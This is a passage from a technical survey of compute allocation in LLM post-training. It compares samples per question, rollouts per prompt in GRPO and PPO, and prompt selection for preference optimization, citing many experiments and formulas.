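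*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a schedule that uses less compute for a model that learns from its own answers. The model draws 2 answers to every problem, 10 more to each problem still unsolved, and 100 more to each that remains unsolved after that. By the coverage formula, a problem with p = 0.5 gets 4.5 draws on average and one with p = 0.05 gets 65. The harder problem therefore yields slightly more correct answers on average, about 3.3 compared with 2.3.

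### More solutions to the same questions

Yuan and colleagues raised K from 1 to 100 on the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K. They fine-tuned each model on the human solutions, then used it to generate new ones. The questions stayed fixed while the number of training examples grew with K. The gains at K = 100 over fine-tuning on the human solutions alone were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy, K = 100 | Correct answers per question | Distinct solutions per question |
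|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct answers but the fewest distinct ones, and it did not improve. Yuan and colleagues think it had overfitted the training questions and so kept giving similar solutions.

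The number of distinct solutions also grows slowly with K. LLaMA-7B produced 2.20 per question at K = 12, 3.94 at K = 50 and 5.25 at K = 100, so each doubling of K added about a third. At that rate, 400 draws from LLaMA-7B would give about nine. Pooling 100 draws from each of four models gave 12.84, and training LLaMA-7B on the pool raised its accuracy to 49.3%. As in Song and colleagues' experiments with preference rankings, answers from new sources seem to add more than extra answers from the same source.

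The same study found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of human-written examples doubled. Yuan and colleagues argue that doubling the number of solutions should help less because it adds no new questions. But when they tried to create more questions, accuracy improved little or not at all, so new questions have to be good to help more than new solutions.

Some hard questions do need several solutions. *CoScale-RL* (2026) fine-tuned a model in seven separate runs on the same 90 combinatorics and probability problems, using from 1 to 10 correct solutions per problem from a teacher, QwQ-32B. Some problems became solvable (at least one of 16 attempts was right) only when the model trained on more solutions. But the larger datasets also allowed more training. The test used the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could solve others.

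*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) enlarged its sources of questions at least sixteenfold by sampling repeatedly from a teacher, and reports significant gains from the larger datasets. At 16 answers per question, its final dataset of 1.2 million examples would need only 75,000 questions. This shows that sampling extra answers is a practical way to grow a dataset, but not that extra answers are better than the same number of new questions.

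In separate experiments with 31,600 examples each, taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing the top 8 or 16, so adding sources for variety can lower the average quality of the questions.

### Questions against solutions at a fixed number of examples

A fairer comparison fixes the number of training examples, so that having more questions means having fewer solutions to each. *OpenMathInstruct-2* made this comparison with solutions from a teacher model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Increasing the number of unique questions from 1,000 to 6,500 improved results on MATH validation problems by 10.5%. The released dataset still has about 23 solutions per question, with 14 million solutions to about 600,000 questions.

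Very small datasets give a different result. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) compared training on 50 questions with one solution each, 25 with two, and 10 with five, and the trained models performed about equally well. Fifty examples can probably teach a model to write out long reasoning, which it may already be able to do, but not much new mathematics. If so, the choice of questions matters little.

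*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) kept the total at 300 examples and varied the number of solutions per problem from one to five. Results on the hardest MATH500 problems peaked with three solutions to each of 100 problems, then declined. The study selected solutions that differed from one another, so part of the gain may come from that selection. It also found that choosing varied questions had a larger effect than choosing varied answers.

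*QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to prove theorems, compared training on 7,500 examples with training on a subset of 4,300 correct solutions, each to a different problem. The subset gave better results on a test of olympiad-level proofs. It left out both repeated problems and incorrect solutions, so the improvement could have come from either omission or from both.

These results are compatible if both the size of the dataset and the number of questions already in it matter. Going from 1,000 questions to 6,500 adds many kinds of problem that the smaller set lacks. A few dozen examples cover only a tiny part of mathematics either way, so including a second or third solution to the same question reduces coverage only slightly.

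The source of the answers matters too, but the evidence conflicts. At equal dataset size, *OpenMathInstruct-2* found that solutions from the strong teacher gave 7.8% better results than those from a weaker student model. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found the reverse. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then had it write its own solution to each problem. Training the original base model on these solutions gave accuracy more than 1 point higher than training on the teachers'.

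Setlur and colleagues' explanation is that a model can fit text from a similar model more easily, so it memorises less. Their student model had already learned from the teacher models, which may be why its own solutions were good enough to use.

### Whether a fixed set of questions sets a limit

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites Setlur and colleagues for the claim that, in rejection sampling fine-tuning, more samples cannot overcome the limits of a fixed set of problems. The paper uses this claim to explain why the best number of rollouts per prompt stops rising in its own online reinforcement learning experiments.

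In the cited experiment, Setlur and colleagues kept the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and drew up to 100 answers per problem from the fine-tuned student. They increased the number of correct solutions in the training data from 10,000 to 50,000. At best, this worked as well as doubling the number of problems with solutions from the teachers. Beyond that point, the results levelled off, and on GSM8K they got worse.

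One such doubling reduces errors modestly. In the same study, the error rate fell in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of teacher-written problems and solutions. Doubling D therefore cuts the error rate by about 3% on MATH and 10% on GSM8K, where a rate of 30% would fall to about 27%.

The experiment does show a plateau, which Setlur and colleagues attribute to incorrect or irrelevant steps in solutions that still end with the right answer, not simply to the lack of new problems. To test this, they inserted more such steps into the training solutions, and the resulting model did worse than the model that had written the solutions. Checking each step better might therefore postpone the plateau without new problems.

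They also got much more from the same problems by using incorrect answers. Their method finds the step where an incorrect solution goes wrong and uses that step as the rejected continuation in DPO. This worked as well as increasing the synthetic data eightfold. Ordinary DPO pairs of correct and incorrect solutions did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit came from locating the mistake, not just from keeping more answers.

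Results from *DART-Math* suggest that the limit also depends on how much the model already knows. Using only MATH's training problems, Tong and colleagues increased the number of solutions from thousands to nearly a million. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but by only about 3 for DeepSeekMath-7B, which had already passed 50% accuracy with the first few thousand solutions. A weaker model learning from a specialist model can evidently use many solutions to the same problems. Tong and colleagues think the range of questions is the bottleneck for DeepSeekMath-7B and that new questions would help it more.

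Deng and colleagues' baseline supports this. They drew 16 answers per problem from the Qwen model and fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on the correct ones. When they increased the number of problems from 15,000 to 100,000, its average on the same six benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 50.2. Prop2Diff reached 49.4 with 590,000 solutions to about 15,000 problems, but used some 150 million draws, compared with about 1.6 million for Deng and colleagues' larger set. However, Deng and colleagues used a different teacher and trained for about four times as many steps on the larger set as on the smaller one, so the number of problems explains only part of the difference.

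More samples per question can thus keep improving a model for a long time when the questions are hard for it and the answers come from a better model. Extra samples stop helping much sooner when a model trains on its own correct answers or already knows most of what the questions can teach. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in online training, where large values of K stopped helping earlier with 500 problems than with 6,000.

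### From correct answers to high-scoring answers

These experiments cover mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and none tests a preference reward model as the filter, so some of the findings do not carry over directly. Keeping the best of K answers gives every prompt one example, so easy prompts cannot crowd out hard ones. But a hard prompt stays in the data even if its best answer is poor, whereas a correctness filter would discard it.

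The easy-prompt bias returns if the developer sets a minimum score, as the LLM-jp-4 project did. The coverage formula then applies with p as the chance that a single answer meets that minimum, and a small K removes many of the prompts the model handles badly.

A tenth correct answer to a mathematics problem is no more correct than the first, but when a reward model ranks the candidates, the tenth may well score higher than the previous nine. However, a larger K also makes it more likely that the highest-scoring candidate is one the reward model overrates. By contrast, for a given mathematics problem, the expected share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning is the same at every K.

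The case for new prompts probably carries over better, because it depends on how much a model can learn from another answer to the same prompt. Open-ended requests often allow many good answers, so the point where more answers stop helping may come later than it does for school mathematics. No experiment here measures that point.

The need for filtering depends on which model writes the answers. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering a teacher's answers and found no significant gain from any. *OpenMathInstruct-2* likewise found that training tolerated up to 20% low-quality solutions. An average answer from a much stronger model is already worth imitating, but Geng and colleagues' fine-tuning test showed that an average answer from the policy itself is not. A developer with a strong teacher can therefore draw few answers per prompt and use the remaining compute for new prompts, while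 one who relies on the policy's own answers needs to draw enough per prompt for selection to improve on the average.

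## Rollouts per prompt in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning generates new rollouts for every update, so a developer divides the compute among the prompts per update (P), the rollouts per prompt (K) and the number of updates. Extra rollouts for one prompt leave less compute for other prompts in the same update, or for later updates that could sample the same prompt again with a better policy.

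### The group baseline

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) turns the K rewards for a prompt into advantages, which determine how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each rollout:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the four answers about the blue sky, the standard deviation is 1.58, so the differences of +1, −2, +2 and −1 become advantages of 0.63, −1.26, 1.26 and −0.63. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ_r. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. It uses this prediction as the baseline, so it works even with K = 1.

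Most recent experiments use tasks with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For this case, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of the K rollouts are correct, GRPO's update for the prompt is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(K-k)}}{K}\,\big(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}\big)$$

where s̄₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct rollouts and s̄₋ is the same average over the incorrect ones. (The formula leaves aside the KL penalty and the limits that GRPO puts on large updates.) The difference in brackets gives the direction, away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones. The factor in front, which is the group's standard deviation, scales the update. With K = 8, it is 0.5 if four answers are correct, 0.33 if one is correct, and zero if all or none are.

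### Groups that carry no signal

The chance that a group provides no signal, p^K + (1 − p)^K, falls as K grows, but with a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean fewer prompts. The table compares ways to divide 512 rollouts among hard prompts that the policy solves with probability p = 0.05.

| K | Prompts | Chance that a group is informative | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 9.5% | 24 |
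| 4 | 128 | 19% | 24 |
| 8 | 64 | 34% | 22 |
| 16 | 32 | 56% | 18 |
| 64 | 8 | 96% | 8 |

Each row averages about 26 correct answers. At K = 2, nearly all of them are in separate groups, while at K = 64 each group has about three. A larger K makes each group more likely to be informative but leaves fewer informative groups in total.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, a study of robot control, express the same trade-off as the expected number of rollouts per informative group:

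$$\frac{K}{1-p^{K}-(1-p)^{K}}$$

At p = 0.05, the number of rollouts per informative group is 21 for K = 2, 24 for K = 8 and 67 for K = 64. K = 2 and K = 3 always give the same number, because both equal 1/(p(1 − p)), and larger groups take more. The difference between K = 2 and K = 8 is small for hard prompts but much larger at p = 0.5, where K = 2 takes 4 rollouts and K = 8 takes about 8.

Real collections contain prompts of every difficulty. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on the 215,608 mathematics problems of Big-Math, measured over 64 attempts per problem, to calculate the share of groups that would carry no signal. It was 59% at K = 4, 44% at K = 8, 32% at K = 16 and 17% at K = 64. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never, so about 11% would have carried no signal at any K they tried. At these rates, 512 rollouts on randomly chosen problems would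 give about 52 informative groups at K = 4, 36 at K = 8 and 7 at K = 64.

The share of uninformative groups also changes during training. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts and K = 8, it rose towards 100% as the policy mastered more of the prompts. A K that suits the start of a run may therefore produce few informative groups near the end, unless harder prompts replace the mastered ones.

### How large a group one prompt needs

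A larger group gives a better estimate of how the policy should change on its prompt. To measure this, Bay and Yearick compare the average update from groups of K with the update that very large groups would give. They use a simplified model in which each prompt has a single adjustable parameter. These are the smallest values of K that reach a given share of the full update:

| Chance of a correct answer | 90% of the full update | 95% of the full update |
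|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 69 |

K is approximately 1/(8ε p(1 − p)), where ε is the acceptable shortfall. This formula underestimates K for very hard or very easy prompts, giving 53 instead of 69 in the last row. At the common choice of K = 8, a prompt with p = 0.5 gets 93% of its full update on average and one with p = 0.05 gets 54%.

Larger groups also give a more reliable gradient direction, an effect that cannot appear in a model with one parameter. If the gradients of individual answers vary equally, the variance of s̄₊ − s̄₋ is proportional to 1/k + 1/(K − k). This sum is 2 for one right and one wrong answer, 1.14 for one right answer in eight, and 0.35 for three in 64.

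These figures apply to a single prompt, so they do not show how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prompts. At p = 0.05, using 72 rollouts on one prompt gives it a little over 95% of its full update, while splitting them into groups of 8 gives nine prompts 54% of theirs.

In GRPO, K also affects how much weight prompts of different difficulty receive. In Bay and Yearick's model, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p) at K = 2 and approaches √(p(1 − p)) for large K. At K = 2, the average update for a prompt with p = 0.05 is therefore 19% as large as for one with p = 0.5, and this rises to 44% in the limit of large K. Increasing K shifts training towards the hardest and easiest prompts, even if the mix of prompts stays the same.

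Larger groups helped in small experiments, but the papers explain the benefit differently. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM* (2025) tried K = 2, 4 and 8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the training objective fluctuated less as K rose, which it attributes to a more stable mean and standard deviation. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) attributes GRPO's improvement with K mainly to fewer groups without a signal. Its method, which uses the order of the answers as well as their correctness, worked well even with small groups, and GRPO matched it only at large K.

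### Training against a learned reward model

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues tested K with a learned reward model, which makes their experiment the closest to preference training. They trained GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, using PPO with K set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each update used 128 prompts, so the batch grew from 128 rollouts at K = 1 to 2,048 at K = 16, while the number of updates stayed the same. The experiment shows what extra rollouts add when compute increases to generate them, but not whether they are better than extra prompts or updates.

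Most of the improvement came between K = 1 and K = 4, and on mathematics and programming it clearly slowed after that. Hou and colleagues also compared PPO with GRPO, using reward models of two sizes. The figures are averages over five reasoning and general knowledge benchmarks, on which the model scored 50.7 before this training.

| Algorithm and size of reward model | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
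| PPO, 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, 9 billion parameters | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| PPO, 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 32 billion parameters | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Quadrupling K, the number of answers sampled per prompt, added between 0.1 and 1.1 points. Switching to the larger reward model at K = 4 added 1.2 points with PPO and 1.6 with GRPO, so better scoring improved results more than sampling additional answers. Hou and colleagues recommend a K of about 4 or 8.

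On AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat quality, performance dropped significantly at K = 16. Hou and colleagues had removed its mathematics and reasoning questions to measure general preferences. Of the tests they used, this one was the most relevant to preference training, and its results left the most doubt about the benefit of large groups.

They also collected more than 200,000 prompts and tracked the policy's performance as it trained on them. Reasoning scores rose quickly and then barely changed, although the reward kept rising. From this they conclude that adding prompts brings little improvement. But the later checkpoints had also gone through more updates and moved further from the answers on which the reward model was trained. Comparing small and large sets of prompts at the same number of updates would isolate the effect of the number of prompts.

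### Dividing compute among prompts, rollouts and updates

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues varied all three quantities. They measured compute by the total number of rollouts,

$$C=P\times K\times M$$

where M is the number of updates. Counting generated tokens instead gave nearly the same results. The experiments took about 120,000 hours on H200 processors and used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All the tasks were mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

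They built an easy set of 6,000 problems, which the Qwen model solved in 30–60% of attempts, and a hard set of 5,000, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts. They varied P from 32 to 1,024 and K from 8 to 2,048, with a limit on batch size. For each K, they fitted a curve of validation reward against compute, then found which curve was highest at each budget.

With P = 32, the best K rose with the budget. Runs with small K improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with large K started slowly and kept improving for longer. On the easy set, the best K stopped rising at 512, even though the tests went up to 2,048. On the hard set, it stopped at a lower value, and K = 512 gave a worse final result than smaller values.

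Smaller groups work better on hard problems, even though a hard problem needs many attempts before one succeeds. A very large group also spends hundreds of rollouts on problems the policy cannot solve at all. Cheng and colleagues argue that smaller groups let the policy update more often on the problems where it already has some success. At p = 0.05, a fixed number of rollouts also yields about three times as many informative groups at K = 2 as at K = 64.

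The best K also depends on the goal. On the easy set, large groups mainly raised the share of problems with all four test answers right, so they made the policy more consistent. On the hard set, they mainly raised the share with at least one right answer in four. For problems the model had failed 128 times in a row, larger groups kept raising the share with at least one right answer, but K = 64 was best for getting all four right.

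The value of 512 does not carry over to other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct also did better with groups larger than 8 at high budgets, but on easy problems their validation reward levelled off or fell at K = 128. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best K appeared to fall as P increased, to 16 at P = 1,024. The limit on batch size may explain this, since 1,024 prompts with 16 rollouts each already fill the largest batch allowed for the hard set.

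Changing K had a bigger effect than changing P. On the easy set, validation reward varied by 9.2% across values of K and 1.9% across values of P. On the hard set, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%. The full set of experiments covered eight doublings of K but only five of P, so K's wider range may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing K according to the budget, using the smallest P that keeps training stable, and spending the rest on updates.

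They also varied n, the number of distinct problems. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to K = 512. With 500, the best K was 256, and K = 512 led to overfitting. The best K was therefore higher with more problems, but a difference of one doubling between two dataset sizes is too little evidence for a general rule.

The likely reason is overfitting. Each problem receives C/n rollouts at any K, so ten million rollouts give 1,667 to each of 6,000 problems and 20,000 to each of 500. Large groups outperform small ones only at high budgets, and with 500 problems the policy overfits before it reaches those budgets. Prompts and rollouts therefore complement each other here, since more distinct problems make a larger K worth using.

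### Why rollouts can be worth more than updates

For a single problem, theory favors a small K and many updates. Cheng and colleagues adapt a known result for a simple policy with a separate parameter for each possible answer. After t updates, the policy's shortfall from the best possible performance is at most proportional to

$$\frac{A}{Kt}+\frac{B}{t}$$

where A and B are constants. More rollouts reduce only the first term, while more updates reduce both.

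When training used many problems, larger groups did better at high compute budgets. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference, where an update that improves the policy on one problem can make it worse on another. After training on the easy set, the policy almost never solved some problems that it had originally solved at least 30% of the time. At equal compute, K = 128 left fewer such problems than K = 8 and led to more even progress. On the hard set, K = 128 also left fewer problems entirely unsolved, while K = 8 produced larger gains on a smaller subset.

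These distributions show uneven progress but do not establish its cause. Small groups give noisy updates, and noise alone could make the policy drift towards success on some problems and failure on others. Measuring how an update from one group changes performance on the remaining problems would distinguish between the two explanations.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether large groups help by providing a more accurate baseline. With P = 128, they compared K = 256, K = 64 and a mixed version that generated 256 rollouts to calculate the advantages but trained on a random 64 of them. The mixed version did about as well as K = 64, and both did worse than K = 256, so a more accurate baseline added almost nothing. The benefit came from training on all the rollouts, which they interpret as broader exploration. When only one answer in 256 is correct, a random selection of 64 leaves it out three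 times in four, so the mixed version discards most of these rare successes.

*BroRL* (2025) gives another reason for large groups. An update raises the probability of the correct answers in the group, but because all probabilities must add up to one, correct answers outside the group can lose probability. *BroRL* proves that the potentially harmful term from unsampled answers shrinks as K grows, and therefore uses very large groups. Cheng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that larger groups can restart progress when more updates no longer help.

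### Dividing a batch of fixed size

Hardware often sets the number of rollouts per update, so using more rollouts per prompt (K) means using fewer prompts (P). Cheng and colleagues tested this case with batches such as 8,192 rollouts. On the easy set, more prompts with fewer rollouts each worked better for short training runs, and the reverse was true for long ones. On the hard set, the best division alternated between these two approaches as training lengthened. They suggest that the policy first needs enough rollouts per prompt to get any signal, then more prompts to avoid overfitting the few problems it can solve, and later more rollouts per prompt again.

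Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured the effect on a single update. They estimated the true gradient from a large separate sample, then calculated its cosine similarity to the gradient from a batch, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. With 4,096 rollouts, GRPO's cosine similarity at K = 16 was within 0.015 of its value at the best group size, on both mathematics problems and simulated control tasks.

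On this measure, the division matters little once K is moderate. However, the test included hardly any prompts that need large groups under the group-size law, because Wei and colleagues had kept only mathematics problems that a related model solved between one and four times in five attempts. They also measured the direction of individual updates, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured performance after many updates, over which small effects can add up.

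Wei and colleagues' training runs provide some evidence on P. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 problems for 800 updates at each batch size. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks. For PPO, they come from the best of its three settings.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO's prompts × K | GRPO | PPO, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
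| 64 | 8 × 8 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 16 × 16 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 64 × 16 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| 4,096 | 256 × 16 | 48.1 | 48.2 |

From the fourth row on, GRPO's K stays at 16 and only P grows. Going from 16 prompts to 64 added 1.8 points, but going from 64 to 256 added nothing, though each step quadrupled the compute. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that P has to be large enough but matters little beyond that point.

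The PPO column shows results with one rollout per prompt. With 16 rollouts per update, PPO trained on 16 problems and GRPO on four, and PPO scored 1.9 points higher. This lead is probably due mostly to the critic, because PPO's cosine similarity hardly depended on the group size. From 1,024 rollouts per update on, the two methods did equally well, although PPO still used 16 times as many prompts. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern with software agents working in a command-line terminal, where PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 rollouts per update and tied with GRPO at 2,048.

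De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Without Critics?* that groups of 8 episodes did better than larger groups in classic control tasks such as balancing a pole. The episodes in a group had only their timing in common. This is weak evidence about language models, whose groups share a prompt, but it suggests that a group average is a poor baseline when the tasks in the group differ.

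### Two rollouts or hundreds

Published recommendations for K range from 2 to several hundred. "It Takes Two", as summarized in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), found that GRPO with K = 2 matched or exceeded K = 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. The explanation is that GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between right and wrong answers, much as DPO learns from a preference pair. A group with 4 correct answers out of 16 contains 48 right–wrong pairs, but they overlap heavily, like recombined preference pairs.

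Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the compute budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared K = 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. For the same number of problems, K = 32 gave the lowest error but used eight times as many rollouts as K = 4. At equal compute, small groups did best at low budgets and large groups at high ones. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern over a wider range, so a short comparison can favor K = 2 or 4 and a long one K = 64 or more.

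Differences in learning rate may distort such comparisons. A larger K usually means a larger batch, which allows a higher learning rate. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), doubling GRPO's batch at a fixed learning rate raised the number of rollouts needed to reach a target by 67%. When the learning rate increased with the square root of the batch size, the learning curves almost coincided. Cheng and colleagues used this rule, but Tan and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. If they had scaled it with batch size, large groups might have overtaken small ones at a lower budget.

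K also affects how often training returns to each problem. With ten million rollouts and 6,000 problems, K = 8 allows 208 passes over the data, K = 64 allows 26 and K = 512 only three. Tan and colleagues tested repetition by training on smaller sets of problems more times, with the total number of problem visits held constant. Up to 25 passes did no noticeable harm, while 100 passes led to overfitting. For a total of 50,000 visits, 25 passes means using 2,000 problems and 100 passes means using 500. At least in mathematics, adding distinct problems therefore helps little while repetition is moderate, but becomes valuable when a developer would otherwise repeat a small set dozens of times.

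The number of passes does not fully explain overfitting. Some of Wei and colleagues' PPO runs went through the 10,000 problems about 80 times without falling behind GRPO, although each pass used only one rollout per problem and they kept the best checkpoint. In Cheng and colleagues' test with 500 problems, K = 512 made fewer passes than K = 256 at the same budget but still did worse at high budgets. The total number of rollouts used on each problem may predict overfitting better than the number of passes.

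Practical recipes mostly fall between the extremes. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used K = 64. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) presents ScaleRL, a recipe whose standard batch has 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, drawn from about 53,000 problems. One pass through the problems takes about 1,100 updates, and long runs make several passes. According to Wei and colleagues, ScaleRL runs with larger batches improved more slowly at first but reached a higher final level, much like runs with larger groups in *IsoCompute Playbook*.

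Time is a separate constraint from the number of rollouts. With P = 32, ten million rollouts take about 39,000 updates at K = 8 and 610 at K = 512, and each update must wait for the previous one, or at least for a recent version of the policy. Larger batches also use the hardware more efficiently, because each generation step reads the model's weights once for all the answers in progress. A developer with a deadline may therefore choose a larger K than one who counts only rollouts.

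### From checkable answers to preference scores

Apart from Hou and colleagues' experiments, nearly all these results come from tasks with checkable answers. A reward model instead gives graded scores, so two answers almost never tie and almost every group provides a training signal. This removes one of the main reasons for a large K. *Prism-GRPO* supplemented a robot's right-or-wrong reward with a graded measure of how cleanly it moved, which let training reach its target success rates with up to 56% fewer rollouts at the same K of 8. A preference reward model's scores are already graded, although small differences between them may be errors.

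GRPO's division by the standard deviation also affects graded scores differently. At K = 2, the two advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the scores differ by 5 points or by 0.01. If the reward model's error is larger than 0.01, the update for a near-tie has an essentially random direction but is as strong as any other. With right-or-wrong rewards and K up to 16, the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.24, which limits how much the division can enlarge an update. Graded scores have no such minimum. In one of Wei and colleagues' control tasks with graded rewards, the standard deviations of different groups came to differ by a factor of several hundred, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it.

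Larger groups reduce the influence of a single near-tie, but they can also make the policy follow the reward model more closely. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) analyzes a prompt with two possible answers, one of which always receives the higher reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, the fully trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer with a probability of at least 1 − β at K = 2 and at least 1/(1 + β²) in the limit of large groups. For β = 0.1, these minimums are 90% and 99%. Raising K while keeping β fixed may therefore weaken the penalty's effect, which helps only if the reward model is right about which answer is better.

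## Choosing prompts and giving them unequal numbers of samples

Adding a prompt helps little if it resembles prompts already in the dataset, or if the policy learns nothing from its own answers to it. Doubling the number of prompts, n, can therefore have hardly any effect. For the same reason, a fixed compute budget may improve the policy more if some prompts get many answers and others get few.

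### Near-duplicate and reused prompts

The diversity measure d that Song and colleagues proposed uses bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive tokens in the prompts:

$$d=\frac{\text{number of distinct bigrams}}{\text{number of all bigrams}}\times n^{\gamma}$$

The fraction of distinct bigrams falls as prompts repeat one another's wording. The exponent γ, which they set to 0.5, makes each added prompt count for less than the one before. One of their datasets has 12,000 prompts and a d of 18.86. The square root of 12,000 is about 110, so roughly 17% of the dataset's bigrams are distinct.

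They trained models on eight dataset sizes from 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, with K set to 2, 3 and 4, and fitted straight lines to the reward scores. For OPT-1.3B with the ranking loss, the typical error was about 0.5 points for a line in d and 1.1 points for a line in n. This is weaker support for the formula than it seems, because the datasets all came from one source and the larger ones contained the smaller ones, so d rose smoothly with n. Any curve that flattens at large n would fit better than a straight line in n. Fitting a line in √n alone would show whether the bigrams improve the fit.

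A more direct test held both n and K fixed. Song and colleagues added 6,000 prompts to an initial 6,000, choosing each one by drawing two existing prompts at random and taking the candidate with the least bigram overlap with them. The resulting dataset had a d of 19.75, compared with 18.86 when the added prompts were chosen at random. Reward scores were higher in five of six comparisons, and the average gain over all six was 0.25 points. Doubling the random dataset from 12,000 to 24,000 prompts raised the same six scores by an average of 0.9 points, but took twice as many labels. Choosing for novelty gave about a quarter of the benefit of doubling n, although differences this small could be noise.

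A prompt can also be familiar because the model has already trained on it. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute compared DPO on prompts from the supervised training data with DPO on unused prompts from the same source datasets. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, and combining the two sets gave the best, though this may be because the combined set presumably contained more prompts. Reused prompts evidently keep much of their value. Raghavendra and colleagues saw a larger drop in performance from reuse, which led them to keep the two stages' prompts separate.

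### Hard prompts in preference optimization

In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao and colleagues ranked about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts by their ten-answer average reward, from hard (low) to easy (high). They ran DPO on the hardest quarter and on random samples of the same size from the remaining prompts. They also compared the full dataset with a random 30% and with the easiest 30%. K was five in every run. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

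| Training prompts | Tülu 3, after supervised training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 18.1 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| Hardest 25% | 24.2 | 26.0 | 34.3 |
| Equal number of easier prompts | 29.5 | 28.6 | 34.8 |
| All | 34.4 | 29.2 | n/a |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 27.9 | n/a |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 31.4 | n/a |

Training Tülu 3 on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave a win rate 5 points lower than training it on the same number of easier prompts. Removing that quarter from the full dataset slightly improved both Tülu 3 and Mistral. Going from a random 30% of the dataset to all of it more than tripled n but added only about a point. Training on only the easiest 30% beat training on the full dataset by 4.5 points for Tülu 3 and 2.2 for Mistral.

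These figures probably overstate the benefit of pruning. Xiao and colleagues tried shares of the Tülu 3 dataset from 10% to 50%, and performance peaked at 30% on AlpacaEval 2, the same test used to measure the gain. On Arena-Hard, the easiest 30% beat the full dataset by only 1.3 points for Tülu 3 and 1.9 for Mistral.

Pruning reduces the number of gradient steps but not the amount of generation. Sampling ten answers for each of 61,000 prompts produces 610,000 answers, twice as many as building pairs from five answers per prompt requires. Using a difficulty ranking from another model could reduce the number of answers needed. The rankings for Tülu 3 and a Llama model had a correlation of 0.68, and their hardest quarters, of roughly 15,000 prompts each, shared more than 9,000 prompts.

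Xiao and colleagues think weaker models lack the ability to learn from hard prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest of the three, showed almost no gap. Introducing the prompts from easy to hard did not help Tülu 3, and neither did using higher-quality chosen answers. But a low average reward may also mean that the reward model gives low scores to that type of request, whatever the quality of the answers. The preference for easy prompts is not universal, since Pre-PPO, a selection method for online training, favors prompts with low reward scores.

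### A rollout budget as a knapsack

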